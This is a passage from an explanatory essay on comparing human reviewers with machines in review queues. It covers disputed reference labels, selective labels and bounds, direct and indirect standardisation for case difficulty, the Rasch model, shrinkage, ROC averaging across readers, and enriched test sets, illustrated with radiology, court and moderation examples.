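Another striking result in the paper is based on very few positive cases. In detecting an enlarged heart, radiologists and Gemini 3 had nearly equal F1 scores overall, at 0.68 and 0.66 (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value). On the 162 X-rays where the experts were unanimous, radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. But only 6 of those X-rays were positive, and plain accuracy was 98% for radiologists and 91% for Gemini 3.

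Low agreement among experts doesn't limit how high a machine can score. If the majority answer counts as correct, a model that always predicted it would score 100% even on cases that split the experts three to two. Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reached an F1 of 67% on uncertain data and people reached 57%. They think chance could explain such results, but a machine may also be better than any single expert at predicting what most experts will say.

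Five opinions are too few to tell a difficult case from one with no clear answer. If five people voted by tossing coins, the majority would average 69% of the votes, and the vote would be unanimous about 6% of the time. Some of the cases that split three to two may have no answer that a larger panel would agree on.

Elangovan and colleagues also analysed about 200,000 German breast screenings, but the human accuracy figures from that analysis are unusable. Two doctors had read each scan, and a third label settled disagreements. There was no separate doctor's reading to compare with these reference labels, so the researchers picked one of the labels at random and treated it as the human answer. On the 185,245 scans where the doctors agreed, that answer had to be correct, so the human score was 100%. The AI scored 58%. An organisation makes a milder version of this mistake whenever a reviewer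 also sits on the panel that sets the correct answer.

### Ways to settle the answer

| Method | Cost | Whom it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | Little labour, but often a wait of months or years | A machine trained to predict that outcome |
| Blinded expert panel | Several expert opinions per case, plus discussion | Reviewers who share the panel's training |
| Majority vote | At least three opinions per case | Whichever side answers like the typical voter |
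| Senior reviewer | One opinion per case | Reviewers whom that person trained |
| Spread of expert answers | Five or more opinions per case | A machine that gives probabilities |

**Later outcomes** often measure something slightly different from what reviewers have to decide, even though they seem the most objective standard. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) discusses hotlines for reporting child abuse. Call workers decide whether a child is at risk and a social worker should visit the family, while the software predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. Many children at risk need help other than removal, so a call worker who rightly requests a visit may appear to have raised a false alarm. The visit may also reduce the risk and so prevent the removal that would have shown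 the call worker was right.

Later outcomes work best when they directly answer the question reviewers were asked, as when a cardholder confirms that a payment was fraudulent. Successful appeals are weaker evidence, because only some people appeal. When an outcome doesn't match the reviewers' question, scoring them against it puts them at a disadvantage to a machine trained on that outcome.

Blinded panels can correct individual mistakes if the members write down their answers before they discuss the case. Having three experts judge all 2,000 escalated cases would take 6,000 opinions, three times the reviewers' own work. Asking two experts, and a third only if they disagree, takes fewer opinions. If each expert is independently right 90% of the time, the first two will disagree on 18% of cases, so the average case needs 2.18 opinions. The final answer would be right 97.2% of the time, the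 same as with three opinions on every case.

The third expert doesn't make the answer certain, however. Elangovan and colleagues point out that an adjudicator's label is just another expert's opinion and that a different adjudicator might have chosen the other answer. The organisation should therefore record a case settled two to one as uncertain. If a panel can't settle a case, the report should put it in a separate group, since leaving it out would make the queue look easier than it is.

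**Majority votes** without discussion are quicker, but they depend on who votes and on whether the voters make different mistakes. Some recent evidence comes from panels of large language models, which are cheap enough to appeal to an organisation that can't afford experts. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three models judged whether pairs of statements in privacy policies contradicted each other. On one set of 293 pairs, the strictest model found a contradiction in 6.5% and the most lenient in 16.4%. Of the 33 contradictions the panel confirmed, 16 were two-to-one votes against the strictest model, so a different choice of members could have changed nearly half of them.

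Models also repeat each other's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts by one judging model on a health benchmark. Three language models repeated those verdicts 55.8% of the time, compared with a baseline of 27.5%. Their majority vote was never more accurate than the best single judge, although the researchers picked that judge using the same cases, which favours it. If the machine in a review queue is a language model, a panel of similar models would probably be biased towards its verdicts.

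A vote can also hide ambiguity. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied AI judges that checked claims with conflicting evidence. When the judges had no option to report a conflict, a panel of three picked a side in 88.7% of these cases and a single judge in 84.0%. A second dataset showed no such effect. When the judges had that option, the panel still wrongly picked a side in 27 cases the researchers examined, and in 13 of them one judge had declined to do so. Human panels may behave differently, but storing every vote takes almost no effort and keeps the dissent visible.

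A senior reviewer is the cheapest expert option. In content moderation, that person may have the authority to decide what a rule means, in which case their ruling is correct by definition. A senior radiologist has no such authority over whether a bone is broken. The organisation can test a senior reviewer's consistency by repeating some cases unannounced several weeks later. If the two answers differ on 18% of yes-or-no cases, the reviewer's error rate is at least 10%, because two independent attempts with a 10% error rate would differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The rate could be higher, because the test can't detect mistakes that the reviewer makes both times.

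**Scoring against the spread of expert answers** avoids choosing a single correct one. If three experts say yes and two say no, a reviewer who answers yes earns 0.6 points and one who answers no earns 0.4. An expert from the same pool would average 0.52 and nobody could earn more than 0.6, so scores are hard to interpret unless the report also gives these two benchmarks.

Some versions score probabilities by their squared error, which can be unfair to reviewers. On the same case, where 60% of experts say yes, a machine that gives a 60% probability of yes has an expected squared error of 0.24 against a randomly chosen expert. A reviewer who has to answer yes or no and says yes has an expected squared error of 0.40. For a fair comparison, the organisation should either ask reviewers for probabilities too or convert the machine's probabilities to yes-or-no answers.

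### Outcomes that exist only after one decision

In some queues, the decision determines whether the correct answer can ever be known. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that defendant, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It is worse than a missing biopsy, because a doctor could have ordered the biopsy, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

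Inverse-probability weighting can correct for missing outcomes only if every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome recorded. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain why that condition often fails. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so court records may contain no outcomes for them.

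One proposal is to treat the experts' decision as correct wherever experts almost always decide the same way. It was tested on records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. It made little difference to the model's measured performance, probably because there were few calls that workers would almost certainly have screened out. The approach assumes that experts are right when they are consistent, but they may simply share a prejudice. That risk may be reasonable when training a model, but using the approach to measure reviewers is circular because it counts their most uniform decisions as correct without checking any of them.

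### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called contraction, which relies on differences in leniency between judges. In an invented example, a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a lenient judge and another 1,000 to a strict judge. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 120 fail to return. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 80 fail to return.

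The analyst starts with the lenient judge's 900 releases, since their outcomes are known. The machine ranks these defendants by risk, and the analyst removes the riskiest 200. That leaves 700, the same number as the strict judge released. If 60 of the 700 failed to return, the machine's failure rate is 60 out of 1,000 defendants, or 6%, compared with 8% for the strict judge.

The comparison requires a yes-or-no outcome and judges who differ in leniency but receive similar cases, which random assignment provides. The method can't evaluate a machine that would release more than 90% of defendants, because no judge here was that lenient. The lenient judge also needs a large caseload. If each judge had 1,000 defendants, the 2-point difference would have a margin of error of ±2.2 points and could be chance.

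Even with unlimited data, contraction doesn't test the machine working alone. The lenient judge has already detained 100 people, perhaps because of something in the courtroom that the machine can't see, and the method counts the machine as detaining them too. Suppose that the machine, choosing 700 people to release from all 1,000, would have released 40 of those 100 and 660 of the others, and that 50 of the 660 failed to return. Nobody observed how the 40 would have behaved, so the machine's total could be anywhere from 50 to 90 failures. That is 5% to 9% of the 1,000 people, so its failure rate could be lower or higher than the strict judge's 8%.

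Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) generalize this point in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. They describe the failure rate from contraction as one point in the set of values the data allow, and calculate the limits of that set instead.

### Bounds when reviewers know more than the machine

Comparing the judge and the machine on the same cases removes much of the uncertainty. Suppose the machine would also have released 700 of the strict judge's 1,000 defendants.

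| Strict judge's caseload | Defendants | Failed to return |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 620 | 56 |
| Only the judge releases | 80 | 24 |
| Only the machine releases | 80 | Unknown |
| Both detain | 220 | Unknown |

A decision is correct if it releases a defendant who returns or detains one who would not have. With 300 outcomes missing, the judge's accuracy has a range of 30 points, and so does the machine's. Calculating the two ranges separately and subtracting them gives a range of 60 points for the difference. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is far too wide. When the judge and the machine both detain a defendant, they are both right or both wrong, so the missing outcome doesn't affect the difference.

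Only the 160 disagreements remain. Of the 80 defendants whom only the judge released, the judge was right about 56 and the machine about 24. If x of the 80 whom only the machine would release failed to return, the machine would be right about 80 − x of them and the judge about x. The machine's lead is therefore

24 − 56 + (80 − x) − x = 48 − 2x cases

which lies between −11.2 and +4.8 percentage points. The range is now 16 points instead of 60, without any assumption about what the judge knew.

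Guerdan and colleagues applied the method to about 48,000 synthetic records based on a real health programme for high-risk patients. They compared doctors who saw an algorithm's risk score with the algorithm alone. When they assumed a limit on how strongly unrecorded information could have influenced the doctors, their range showed that the algorithm alone would have a lower negative predictive value, the share of people turned away who didn't need the programme. Separately calculated ranges were too wide to show this for most groups of patients. Because the records were synthetic, the researchers don't draw conclusions about the real programme from this result.

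To narrow the range further, the analyst has to assume something about the missing outcomes. Rambachan and colleagues ask how far the failure rate of detained defendants could differ from that of released defendants with the same recorded details. In the next table, the failure rate predicted from those details is 20%, so 16 of the 80 disputed defendants would be expected not to return.

| Assumption | Failures among the 80 | Machine's lead |
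|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 80 | −11.2 to +4.8 points |
| The two judges' caseloads are alike | 0 to 34 | −2.0 to +4.8 points |
| The 80 are one to two times as risky as their records suggest | 16 to 32 | −1.6 to +1.6 points |
| The 80 are exactly as risky as their records suggest | 16 | +1.6 points |

The second row uses the lenient judge's results. In that judge's caseload, at most 90 of the machine's 700 releases were failures. A matching caseload already has 56 known failures, so at most 34 of the 80 can be failures, apart from chance variation.

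The third row allows for the possibility that the judge had good but unrecorded reasons to detain these people. The machine's lead disappears if they are 1.5 times as risky as their records suggest, since 24 of them would then fail to return. Rambachan and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of breakdown point because a reader who knows the courts can judge whether a factor of 1.5 is believable. In personal loan data from a large Australian bank, a credit score seemed more accurate for high-income applicants than for low-income ones, and Rambachan and colleagues calculated how much unrecorded information it would take to remove that difference.

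They also show how to use a substitute outcome. A bank that refused someone a mortgage may still know whether that person defaulted on a credit card. This narrows the range if the substitute matches the real outcome as often among rejected applicants as among accepted ones, which the bank can't check directly.

The last row of the table gives a single answer only by assuming that the judge knew nothing relevant beyond the record. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, need the same assumption to get a single answer about how accuracy trades off against fairness between two groups. Without it, they can still sometimes construct an algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

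For a review queue, that assumption is usually the hardest to defend. Organisations often keep human reviewers because they can phone a claimant or notice something that isn't in the file. A lender could avoid the assumption by approving a small random share of the applications it would otherwise reject, and accepting that some of those loans will go bad. A court can't release defendants at random for the same purpose, so it has to report a range.

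## Adjusting for difficulty when reviewers receive different cases

Managers compare reviewers with one another as well as with the machine, but few queues give everyone the same kind of work. Senior reviewers may take the hardest cases, and the night shift may get different cases from the day shift. The reviewer with the hardest cases can then have the lowest accuracy on the team, even if the reference standard is perfect.

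Suppose reviewers A and B have each decided 1,000 escalated cases, which the organisation sorts into moderate and very hard. These numbers are invented and don't come from the queue of 10,000.

| | Moderate cases | Very hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 92% of 200 | 76% of 800 | 79.2% |
| Reviewer B | 90% of 800 | 70% of 200 | 86.0% |

A is more accurate on both kinds of case but 6.8 points behind overall, which is Simpson's paradox again. The margin of error on that gap is ±3.3 points, so anyone relying on a significance test would pick the wrong reviewer as more accurate.

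### Direct standardisation

Direct standardisation recalculates each reviewer's accuracy as if everyone had faced the same case mix:

standardised accuracy = Σ w × a

Here a is the reviewer's accuracy in one difficulty band, w is that band's share of a standard case mix, and the sum runs over all bands. If the standard mix is half moderate and half very hard, A scores 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 76% = 84% and B scores 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) describes the method's classic use, which is to calculate what a population's death rate would have been if it had the age distribution of a standard population.

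Any standard mix puts A ahead here, by between 2 and 6 points. The choice of mix matters more when each reviewer is better at a different kind of case. If B were right on 94% of moderate cases, A would lead on mixes with less than 75% moderate cases and B on mixes with more. The organisation should therefore choose the mix before it sees the results. The mix of all escalated cases is the natural choice, because the scores then reflect the work the team does.

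Standardising makes the results less precise. A's 4-point lead has a margin of ±4.1 points, so it could be due to chance. Most of that uncertainty comes from B's 200 very hard cases, which now count for half of B's score.

The cases within a band also have to be similar. If A's very hard cases are harder than B's, the adjustment is incomplete and A's 84% is still too low. Narrower bands reduce this problem, but some reviewers will then have no cases in some bands. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, show how badly empty bands can distort a comparison. They imagine two hospitals. The second admits no children, and its death rates for everyone else are a fifth higher than the first's.

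| | Children (25% of patients nationally) | Adults (50%) | Elderly (25%) | Standardised death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Hospital 2 | – | 12% | 24% | 12% |

The worse hospital appears better because its weights add up to only 0.75. Dividing its rate by 0.75 raises it to 16%, but this is still only 7% higher than the first hospital's rate. Leaving children out for both hospitals gives rates of 13.3% and 16%, which match the true difference of a fifth.

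There are thousands of combinations of age, diagnosis and other details, so every hospital has no patients in some of them. Nicholl and colleagues therefore standardise over risk. They fit a model to all patients together, use it to predict each patient's risk of death, and sort the patients into bands with about equal numbers of deaths. They then weight each hospital's death rate in each band as before. In a review queue, the model would predict how likely a typical reviewer is to get a case wrong.

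They tested the new method on about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals. Two of the eight worst hospitals under conventional direct standardisation were not among the worst 40 under the new method. Dividing cases into ten bands gave almost the same ranking as using 25, so an organisation doesn't need very fine bands. But the method can only adjust for details that the model includes.

### Observed-to-expected ratios

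Indirect standardisation keeps each reviewer's own cases and calculates how many errors an average reviewer would have made on them. The observed-to-expected ratio is the reviewer's actual errors divided by this expected number, so a ratio below 1 means the reviewer did better than average. A and B together were wrong on 9.6% of moderate cases and 25.2% of very hard ones. At those rates, A's cases would have produced 220.8 errors. A made 208, which gives a ratio of 0.94. B made 140 errors where 127.2 were expected, which gives a ratio of 1.10.

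The ratio puts A and B in the right order, and it works even when a reviewer has very few cases in some band. Hospital regulators use it widely. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015) describes how Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, multiplied each hospital's ratio by the average death rate and published the result on its Hospital Compare website. The results look like comparable rates, but each still depends on that hospital's own patients.

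The next table shows why this matters. Reviewers C and D are equally good. Both are wrong on 14% of moderate cases and 24% of very hard ones, compared with 10% and 30% for the average reviewer.

| | Moderate cases | Very hard cases | Errors made | Errors expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer C | 200 | 800 | 220 | 260 | 0.85 |
| Reviewer D | 800 | 200 | 160 | 140 | 1.14 |

C and D are both better than average on very hard cases and worse than average on moderate ones. C looks good and D looks bad only because C gets more of the very hard cases. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) gives a more extreme example, in which two hospitals with identical death rates for each kind of patient score 136 and 61 on a scale where 100 is average.

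The ratio can even rank a better performer below a worse one. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021) gives an example with two hospitals and two groups of patients. In the first group, where the expected death rate is 20%, both hospitals have a rate of 10%. In the second, where the expected rate is 10%, hospital A has a rate of 20% and hospital B has 15%. Hospital A's ratio is 1.0 and hospital B's is a worse 1.1, because A has a larger share of its patients in the group where both do better than expected. The paper quotes the statistician Yule's 1934 warning that indirect standardisation is "only safe for the comparison of single pairs of populations". In a review team, the safe comparison is between one reviewer and the average.

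*Leveraging Neural Networks to Profile Health Care Providers* (2023) defends the method by pointing out that the distortion is small when case mixes are similar. Pouw and colleagues also found little distortion among 61 Dutch hospitals, where the share of urgent admissions ranged from 38% to 76%. Giving every hospital the average share changed its ratio by no more than 5.5%, and the five best and five worst hospitals stayed the same. Nicholl and colleagues likewise got very similar results in English data from the ratio and from direct risk standardisation. But hospitals mostly treat a broad range of patients, so a team that sends all its hardest cases to two specialists may be closer to the invented example than to the Dutch hospitals.

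The two methods also measure different things. According to *Doubly Robust Nonparametric Efficient Estimation for Provider Evaluation* (2024), direct standardisation estimates what would have happened if one provider had treated all patients, while the ratio compares a provider's results with those of an average provider treating the same patients. A manager giving feedback to D can use the ratio, because D made more errors than an average reviewer would have on those cases. The manager needs direct standardisation to rank D against C.

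### The Rasch model

Bands treat all the cases in them as equally difficult. The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for analysing test results, gives every case its own difficulty and every person an ability on the same scale:

probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A reviewer whose ability equals a case's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The next table compares two reviewers whose abilities differ by one unit.

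| | Difficulty −2 | Difficulty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 1.5 | 97% | 73% |
| Ability 0.5 | 92% | 50% |

The same difference in ability produces an accuracy gap of 5 percentage points on the easier case and 23 on the harder one, because accuracy on the easier case is already near 100% and has little room to improve. In the queue of 10,000, reviewers lead the machine by 1 point on easy cases and 20 points on escalated ones. On the Rasch scale, these two leads are much closer to each other, at 0.7 and 1.0.

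The model also fits A and B quite well. A's lead is about 0.25 units of ability on moderate cases and 0.31 on very hard ones, so a single number for each reviewer would describe the results almost as well as two percentages. The model would fit C and D's colleagues badly if some were better on moderate cases and others on very hard ones. A reviewer who specialises in medical claims has no single ability for both medical and motor claims, so the organisation should score the two kinds separately.

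The model cannot separate ability from difficulty unless the reviewers' cases overlap. If reviewers A and B never judge the same case, adding 1 to A's ability and 1 to the difficulty of all A's cases leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The data would fit equally well whether A was excellent and had very hard cases or was average and had ordinary ones. Assigning cases to reviewers at random would solve the problem by making their case mixes equal on average. Otherwise, the organisation needs A and B to share some cases, or to be linked through another reviewer, C, who shares some cases with A and others with B.

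When two reviewers judge the same cases independently, the difficulty of the cases cancels out. The number that only A gets right divided by the number that only B gets right estimates e^(ability of A − ability of B). Suppose A and B share 200 cases, and A alone is right on 30 and B alone on 20. The ratio is 1.5, so A's estimated ability is about 0.4 higher, but the 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.97. With 1,000 shared cases and the same proportions, it would run from 0.15 to 0.66. A few dozen shared cases are therefore not enough to separate reviewers who are nearly equal. The organisation should choose the shared cases at random, because getting second opinions only on doubtful decisions favours the second reader.

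### Reviewers with few cases

A reviewer who has been right on all of 16 cases will be at the top of almost any ranking. Shrinkage reduces this effect of chance by moving each reviewer's estimate towards the team average, and it moves estimates based on few cases furthest. A simple version is

shrunken accuracy = team average + n ÷ (n + k) × (reviewer's accuracy − team average)

where n is the reviewer's number of cases. The constant k is the variance of a single result divided by the variance of true accuracy between reviewers. If the team averages 80% and reviewers' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points, k is 0.16 ÷ 0.0025 = 64. The reviewer with 16 correct answers out of 16 then gets an estimate of 84%, while one who was right on 90% of 576 cases gets 89%.

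*Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators*, a study of sepsis care in German hospitals, cites evidence that shrunken estimates predict future performance better than conventional ones. They are less useful for finding a new reviewer who is doing badly, because that person's estimate will stay close to average until more results are available. *Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy* shows the same pattern in transplant centres, where shrinkage changed the estimates for small centres much more than for most large ones. A manager can use shrunken estimates for rankings and bonuses and still check a newcomer's early mistakes individually.

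The organisation should adjust for case difficulty before it shrinks reviewers' accuracy estimates towards the group average. Otherwise, shrinkage will pull the estimate for a reviewer who handles only very hard cases towards an average that mostly reflects easier work.

### Choosing a measure of difficulty

All these methods need some way of telling hard cases from easier ones.

| Measure | Advantage | Main weakness |
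|---|---|---|
| Machine confidence | Available for every case at no cost | May have little to do with what people find hard |
| Agreement between experts | Directly reflects human difficulty | Requires several opinions per case |
| Time taken | Recorded by most review software | Also depends on the reviewer's speed and the length of the file |

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found that machine confidence, the obvious choice for measuring difficulty in a filtered queue, predicted people's accuracy poorly. They used small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. People classified about 82% of the images correctly, and the 13 machine classifiers between 84.5% and 90%.

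The researchers grouped the images by machine confidence and fitted a line to accuracy across the groups. The slope was 1.00 for the machines and 0.11 for people, so as confidence rises from 50% to 90%, fitted accuracy rises by 40 percentage points for the machines and about 4 for people. When the researchers instead measured difficulty by how many machines got an image right, the slopes were 1.00 and 0.08. People were more accurate than the machines on low-confidence images, even though every machine was more accurate overall.

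The slope of 1.00 is unsurprising, because accuracy rises in step with confidence in any classifier whose confidence scores are correct. If the low slope for people held in a review queue, standardising by machine confidence would remove very little of the difference between reviewers' case mixes. But the people in this study labelled tiny everyday pictures, and many of their errors may have been slips that could happen on any image. Professional reviewers probably make a larger share of their errors on cases that are hard for everyone.

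Measures of difficulty based on people's responses gave a different result. When Liu and colleagues grouped images by how long people took or how much they disagreed, both people and machines did worse on the difficult ones. The more recent chest X-ray study by Elangovan and colleagues supports this less clearly, because on support devices the radiologists' accuracy rose steadily with expert agreement but Gemini 3's did not.

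A single Rasch scale for people and machines fails when they find different cases hard, because it assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for everyone. Suppose reviewers are right on 95% of sarcastic posts and 60% of blurred images, while the machine is right on 55% of the sarcastic posts and 85% of the blurred images. Sarcastic posts would have to be both easier and harder than blurred images on the same scale. The organisation can still use a human difficulty scale to compare reviewers with each other. To compare reviewers with the machine, it should score both on the same cases, which requires no difficulty scale.

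**Difficulty ratings must not depend on the errors being measured.** If an organisation calls a case hard whenever its reviewer got it wrong, every reviewer will be right on 100% of easy cases and 0% of hard ones, so all of them will have the same standardised accuracy. The problem is easier to overlook when the rating depends on several reviewers' errors. Suppose three reviewers independently judge every case, each has an 80% chance of being right, and no case is harder than any other. If the organisation rates a case as hard when at least one of the three was wrong, chance alone will put about 49% of cases in the hard group, and each reviewer will be right on only about 59% of those.

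The remedy is to measure difficulty using only the other two reviewers' answers. In this example, the reviewer being assessed would then be right on 80% of cases in both groups, as they should be. Liu and colleagues took the same precaution when they measured difficulty by machine agreement, ranking the images with 12 classifiers and testing the thirteenth. If the organisation measures difficulty by time taken, it can use other reviewers' times on the same case or predict a typical time from the case's details. Adjusting for a reviewer's own times could excuse someone who is slow and inaccurate on ordinary cases.

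### Averaging reviewers with different thresholds

Reviewers can also differ in how readily they call a case positive. A cautious moderator removes a post on slight suspicion, while another with the same skill waits for stronger evidence. The cautious one has higher sensitivity but also a higher false-positive rate, the share of truly negative cases called positive (1 − specificity). A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold.

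Suppose both moderators are on the curve sensitivity = √(false-positive rate).

| | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter about evidence | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| More cautious | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Average of the two | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The curve at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.447 |

A machine with the same curve could reach a sensitivity of 0.447 at the average false-positive rate, so it would appear better than equally skilled people. The curve bends downwards, so by Jensen's inequality the midpoint of a straight line between two points on it lies below the curve. The same thing happens when a single reviewer's threshold drifts during the day.

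Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a systematic review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with medical AI used this kind of average or a figure derived from it. They instead use a method from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of several studies. They treat each reader like a separate study, fit a summary ROC curve to the readers' results, and compare the area under it with the area under the machine's curve. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

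They applied this to a well-known comparison of a skin cancer classifier with 22 dermatologists. The average dermatologist had appeared worse than the classifier, but the area under the dermatologists' summary curve was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the classifier. Only 4 of the 22 were clearly worse than the supposed average. For CheXNet, a pneumonia detector tested against four radiologists, the area was 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the radiologists (interval 0.66 to 0.83). The original paper had reported that CheXNet was significantly better on another measure.

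These reanalyses are rough, because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the data off published graphs. A summary curve also extends beyond the thresholds that readers actually used, and its shape there depends on the statistical model. Nor does the curve adjust for some readers having harder cases. A simpler option is to set the machine's threshold to match each reviewer's false-positive rate, compare their sensitivities, and average the differences. For the two moderators and the machine that shares their curve, both differences are zero. This method works best when each reviewer and the machine have judged the same cases.

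### Differing incentives

Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, give an economic explanation for these differences. A decision depends on information, such as how likely a case is to be positive, and on incentives, such as how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. To keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible, a doctor should call a case positive when its probability exceeds

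cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two are equally bad. Two doctors with the same information can therefore have very different error rates without either showing poor judgment. Averaging their error rates produces the misleading result in the previous table.

A harder problem arises when the seriousness of an error varies from case to case. A bank may worry more about a large loan than a small one, even if both borrowers have the same probability of default. Feng and colleagues show that such variation can explain any pair of error rates below the machine's curve, however well informed the person is. In their example, the probability of a positive case is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the variation leads a person who knows every probability exactly to call only the less likely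 half positive. By the paper's own definitions, sensitivity is then 25% and the false-positive rate 75%, which is much worse than tossing a coin. (The paper gives 1/8 and 3/8, apparently because it leaves out a division.)

Error rates alone therefore can't prove that a machine has better information. To make a comparison possible, Feng and colleagues assume that each doctor uses one threshold for all patients, though it may differ between doctors. They apply the method to pre-pregnancy checkups in China, where doctors judged whether couples were at high risk of an abnormal birth. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the false-positive rate averaged 24% with a standard deviation of 23 points, so their thresholds must have differed widely.

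The small number of cases per doctor was another difficulty. The median doctor had about 400 in the data used for the comparison. If about 5% of these were abnormal births, as in the full data, the estimate of the doctor's sensitivity depends on only about 20 cases. For a sensitivity of 28%, roughly the average over all doctors, the margin of error would be about ±19 points. The researchers therefore counted the machine as better only if one point on its curve was better than every plausible value for the doctor. By that test, it outperformed 175 of 584 doctors (30%). A less cautious Bayesian version of the test raised this to 46%.

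The remaining doctors were not necessarily better than the machine, since some had too few cases to tell. The assumption about thresholds is also questionable. The researchers found no strong evidence that doctors with higher false-positive rates had riskier patients, but this doesn't show that each doctor weighed every patient's risks the same way. And as with the child-abuse hotlines, a warning that led to successful treatment would count as a false alarm.

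An organisation that runs a review queue can do more about incentives than these researchers could. It can tell reviewers how to weigh misses against false alarms and score everyone using the same weights. If reviewers are told to be stricter with certain kinds of case, the organisation should compare reviewers separately on each kind. A reviewer who ignores the instructions is applying the wrong threshold, which may need a conversation rather than more training in recognising positives.

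### Test sets that everyone reads

Giving every reviewer the same test cases avoids most of these adjustments. The UK's breast screening programme requires everyone who reads its mammograms (breast X-rays) to take part in PERFORMS, which uses test sets of 60 examinations each. Readers record their opinions online and then see how their results compare with all the other readers'.

In 2023, Yan Chen and colleagues used PERFORMS to compare 552 readers with a commercial AI system. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that the test sets contained 161 normal breasts, 70 with cancer and 9 with benign abnormalities. The sets were enriched, meaning they had a much larger share of cancers than the readers' normal work. A set with the normal share would have to be far larger to include 70 cancers.

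| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 90% | 76% |
| AI at the developer's threshold | 84% | 89% |
| AI at thresholds matched to the readers | 91% | 77% |

Counting benign cases as negative, these figures give an accuracy of about 80% for readers, 88% for the AI at the developer's threshold, and 81% for the AI at the matched thresholds, so nearly all of the AI's apparent lead comes from the choice of threshold. The areas under the ROC curves, 0.88 for readers and 0.93 for the AI, were not significantly different either. That doesn't prove they are equal, and the researchers acknowledged that the test sets were too small to show equivalence at the developer's threshold. Matching the AI to the readers' average may also have made it look slightly better than it was if the readers used different thresholds, for the same reason as with the two moderators.

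The results can't directly predict accuracy in everyday screening, where cancers are much rarer. If 1% of breasts had cancer and the error rates stayed the same, accuracy would be 76% for readers and 89% for the AI at the developer's threshold. But the error rates might change, because people who assemble test sets often pick unusual normal cases as well as cancers, and readers may behave differently in a test.

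Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019), in *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, tested models that looked for four findings on chest X-rays: a collapsed lung, a nodule or mass, a fracture, and an opacity. According to Radiology Today's *AI Improves Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, the researchers sampled a diverse set of images from a broad hospital collection, then adjusted the results to the original population. This adjustment links the results to ordinary work. A panel of radiologists discussed the images, which raised agreement on the labels from about 41% to almost 97%. The two test sets had 1,818 and 1,962 images, according to Physician's Weekly (2019), and the models did about as well as radiologists.

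CheXNeXt, another chest X-ray model, had a smaller enriched test set. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* reports that it contained 420 images, chosen to include at least 50 with each original label. Fifty images are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about 11 percentage points, but the share of each disease in the set cannot be used to estimate its share in a hospital.

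Population adjustment is direct standardisation that uses the original stream of cases as the standard mix. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 X-ray reports mention a possible fracture, and researchers draw 500 images from those 2,000 and 500 from the other 98,000. Each image in the first group then represents 4 cases, and each image in the second represents 196. If a reader is right on 80% of the first group and 98% of the second, the unadjusted accuracy is 89% and the adjusted accuracy is 97.6%.

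Sensitivity is much less stable after this adjustment, for the same reason as in the cancer-scan example. If the reader found 270 of 300 fractures in the first group and missed one in the second, that miss would lower the adjusted sensitivity from 90% to 77%.

An organisation could build a similar test set from its own escalated cases, with extra examples of rare kinds, and give it to every reviewer and the machine. It should record each case's sampling probability so that it can adjust the results to the real queue, and replace the cases before reviewers start to remember them. As with audit cases, mixing the test cases unmarked into ordinary work would give a more realistic result than a separate exam.

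## Telling a harder queue from worse reviewing over time

A manager who sees reviewers' accuracy fall after automation needs to know how much of the fall comes from harder cases and how much from worse decisions. Suppose reviewers in the invented queue were right on 95.2% of cases when they decided all 10,000, and are now right on 77% of the 2,000 that the machine escalates. Their measured accuracy has fallen by 18.2 percentage points. If the organisation kept its records from before automation, it can split the fall between these two causes.

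### Replaying archived cases

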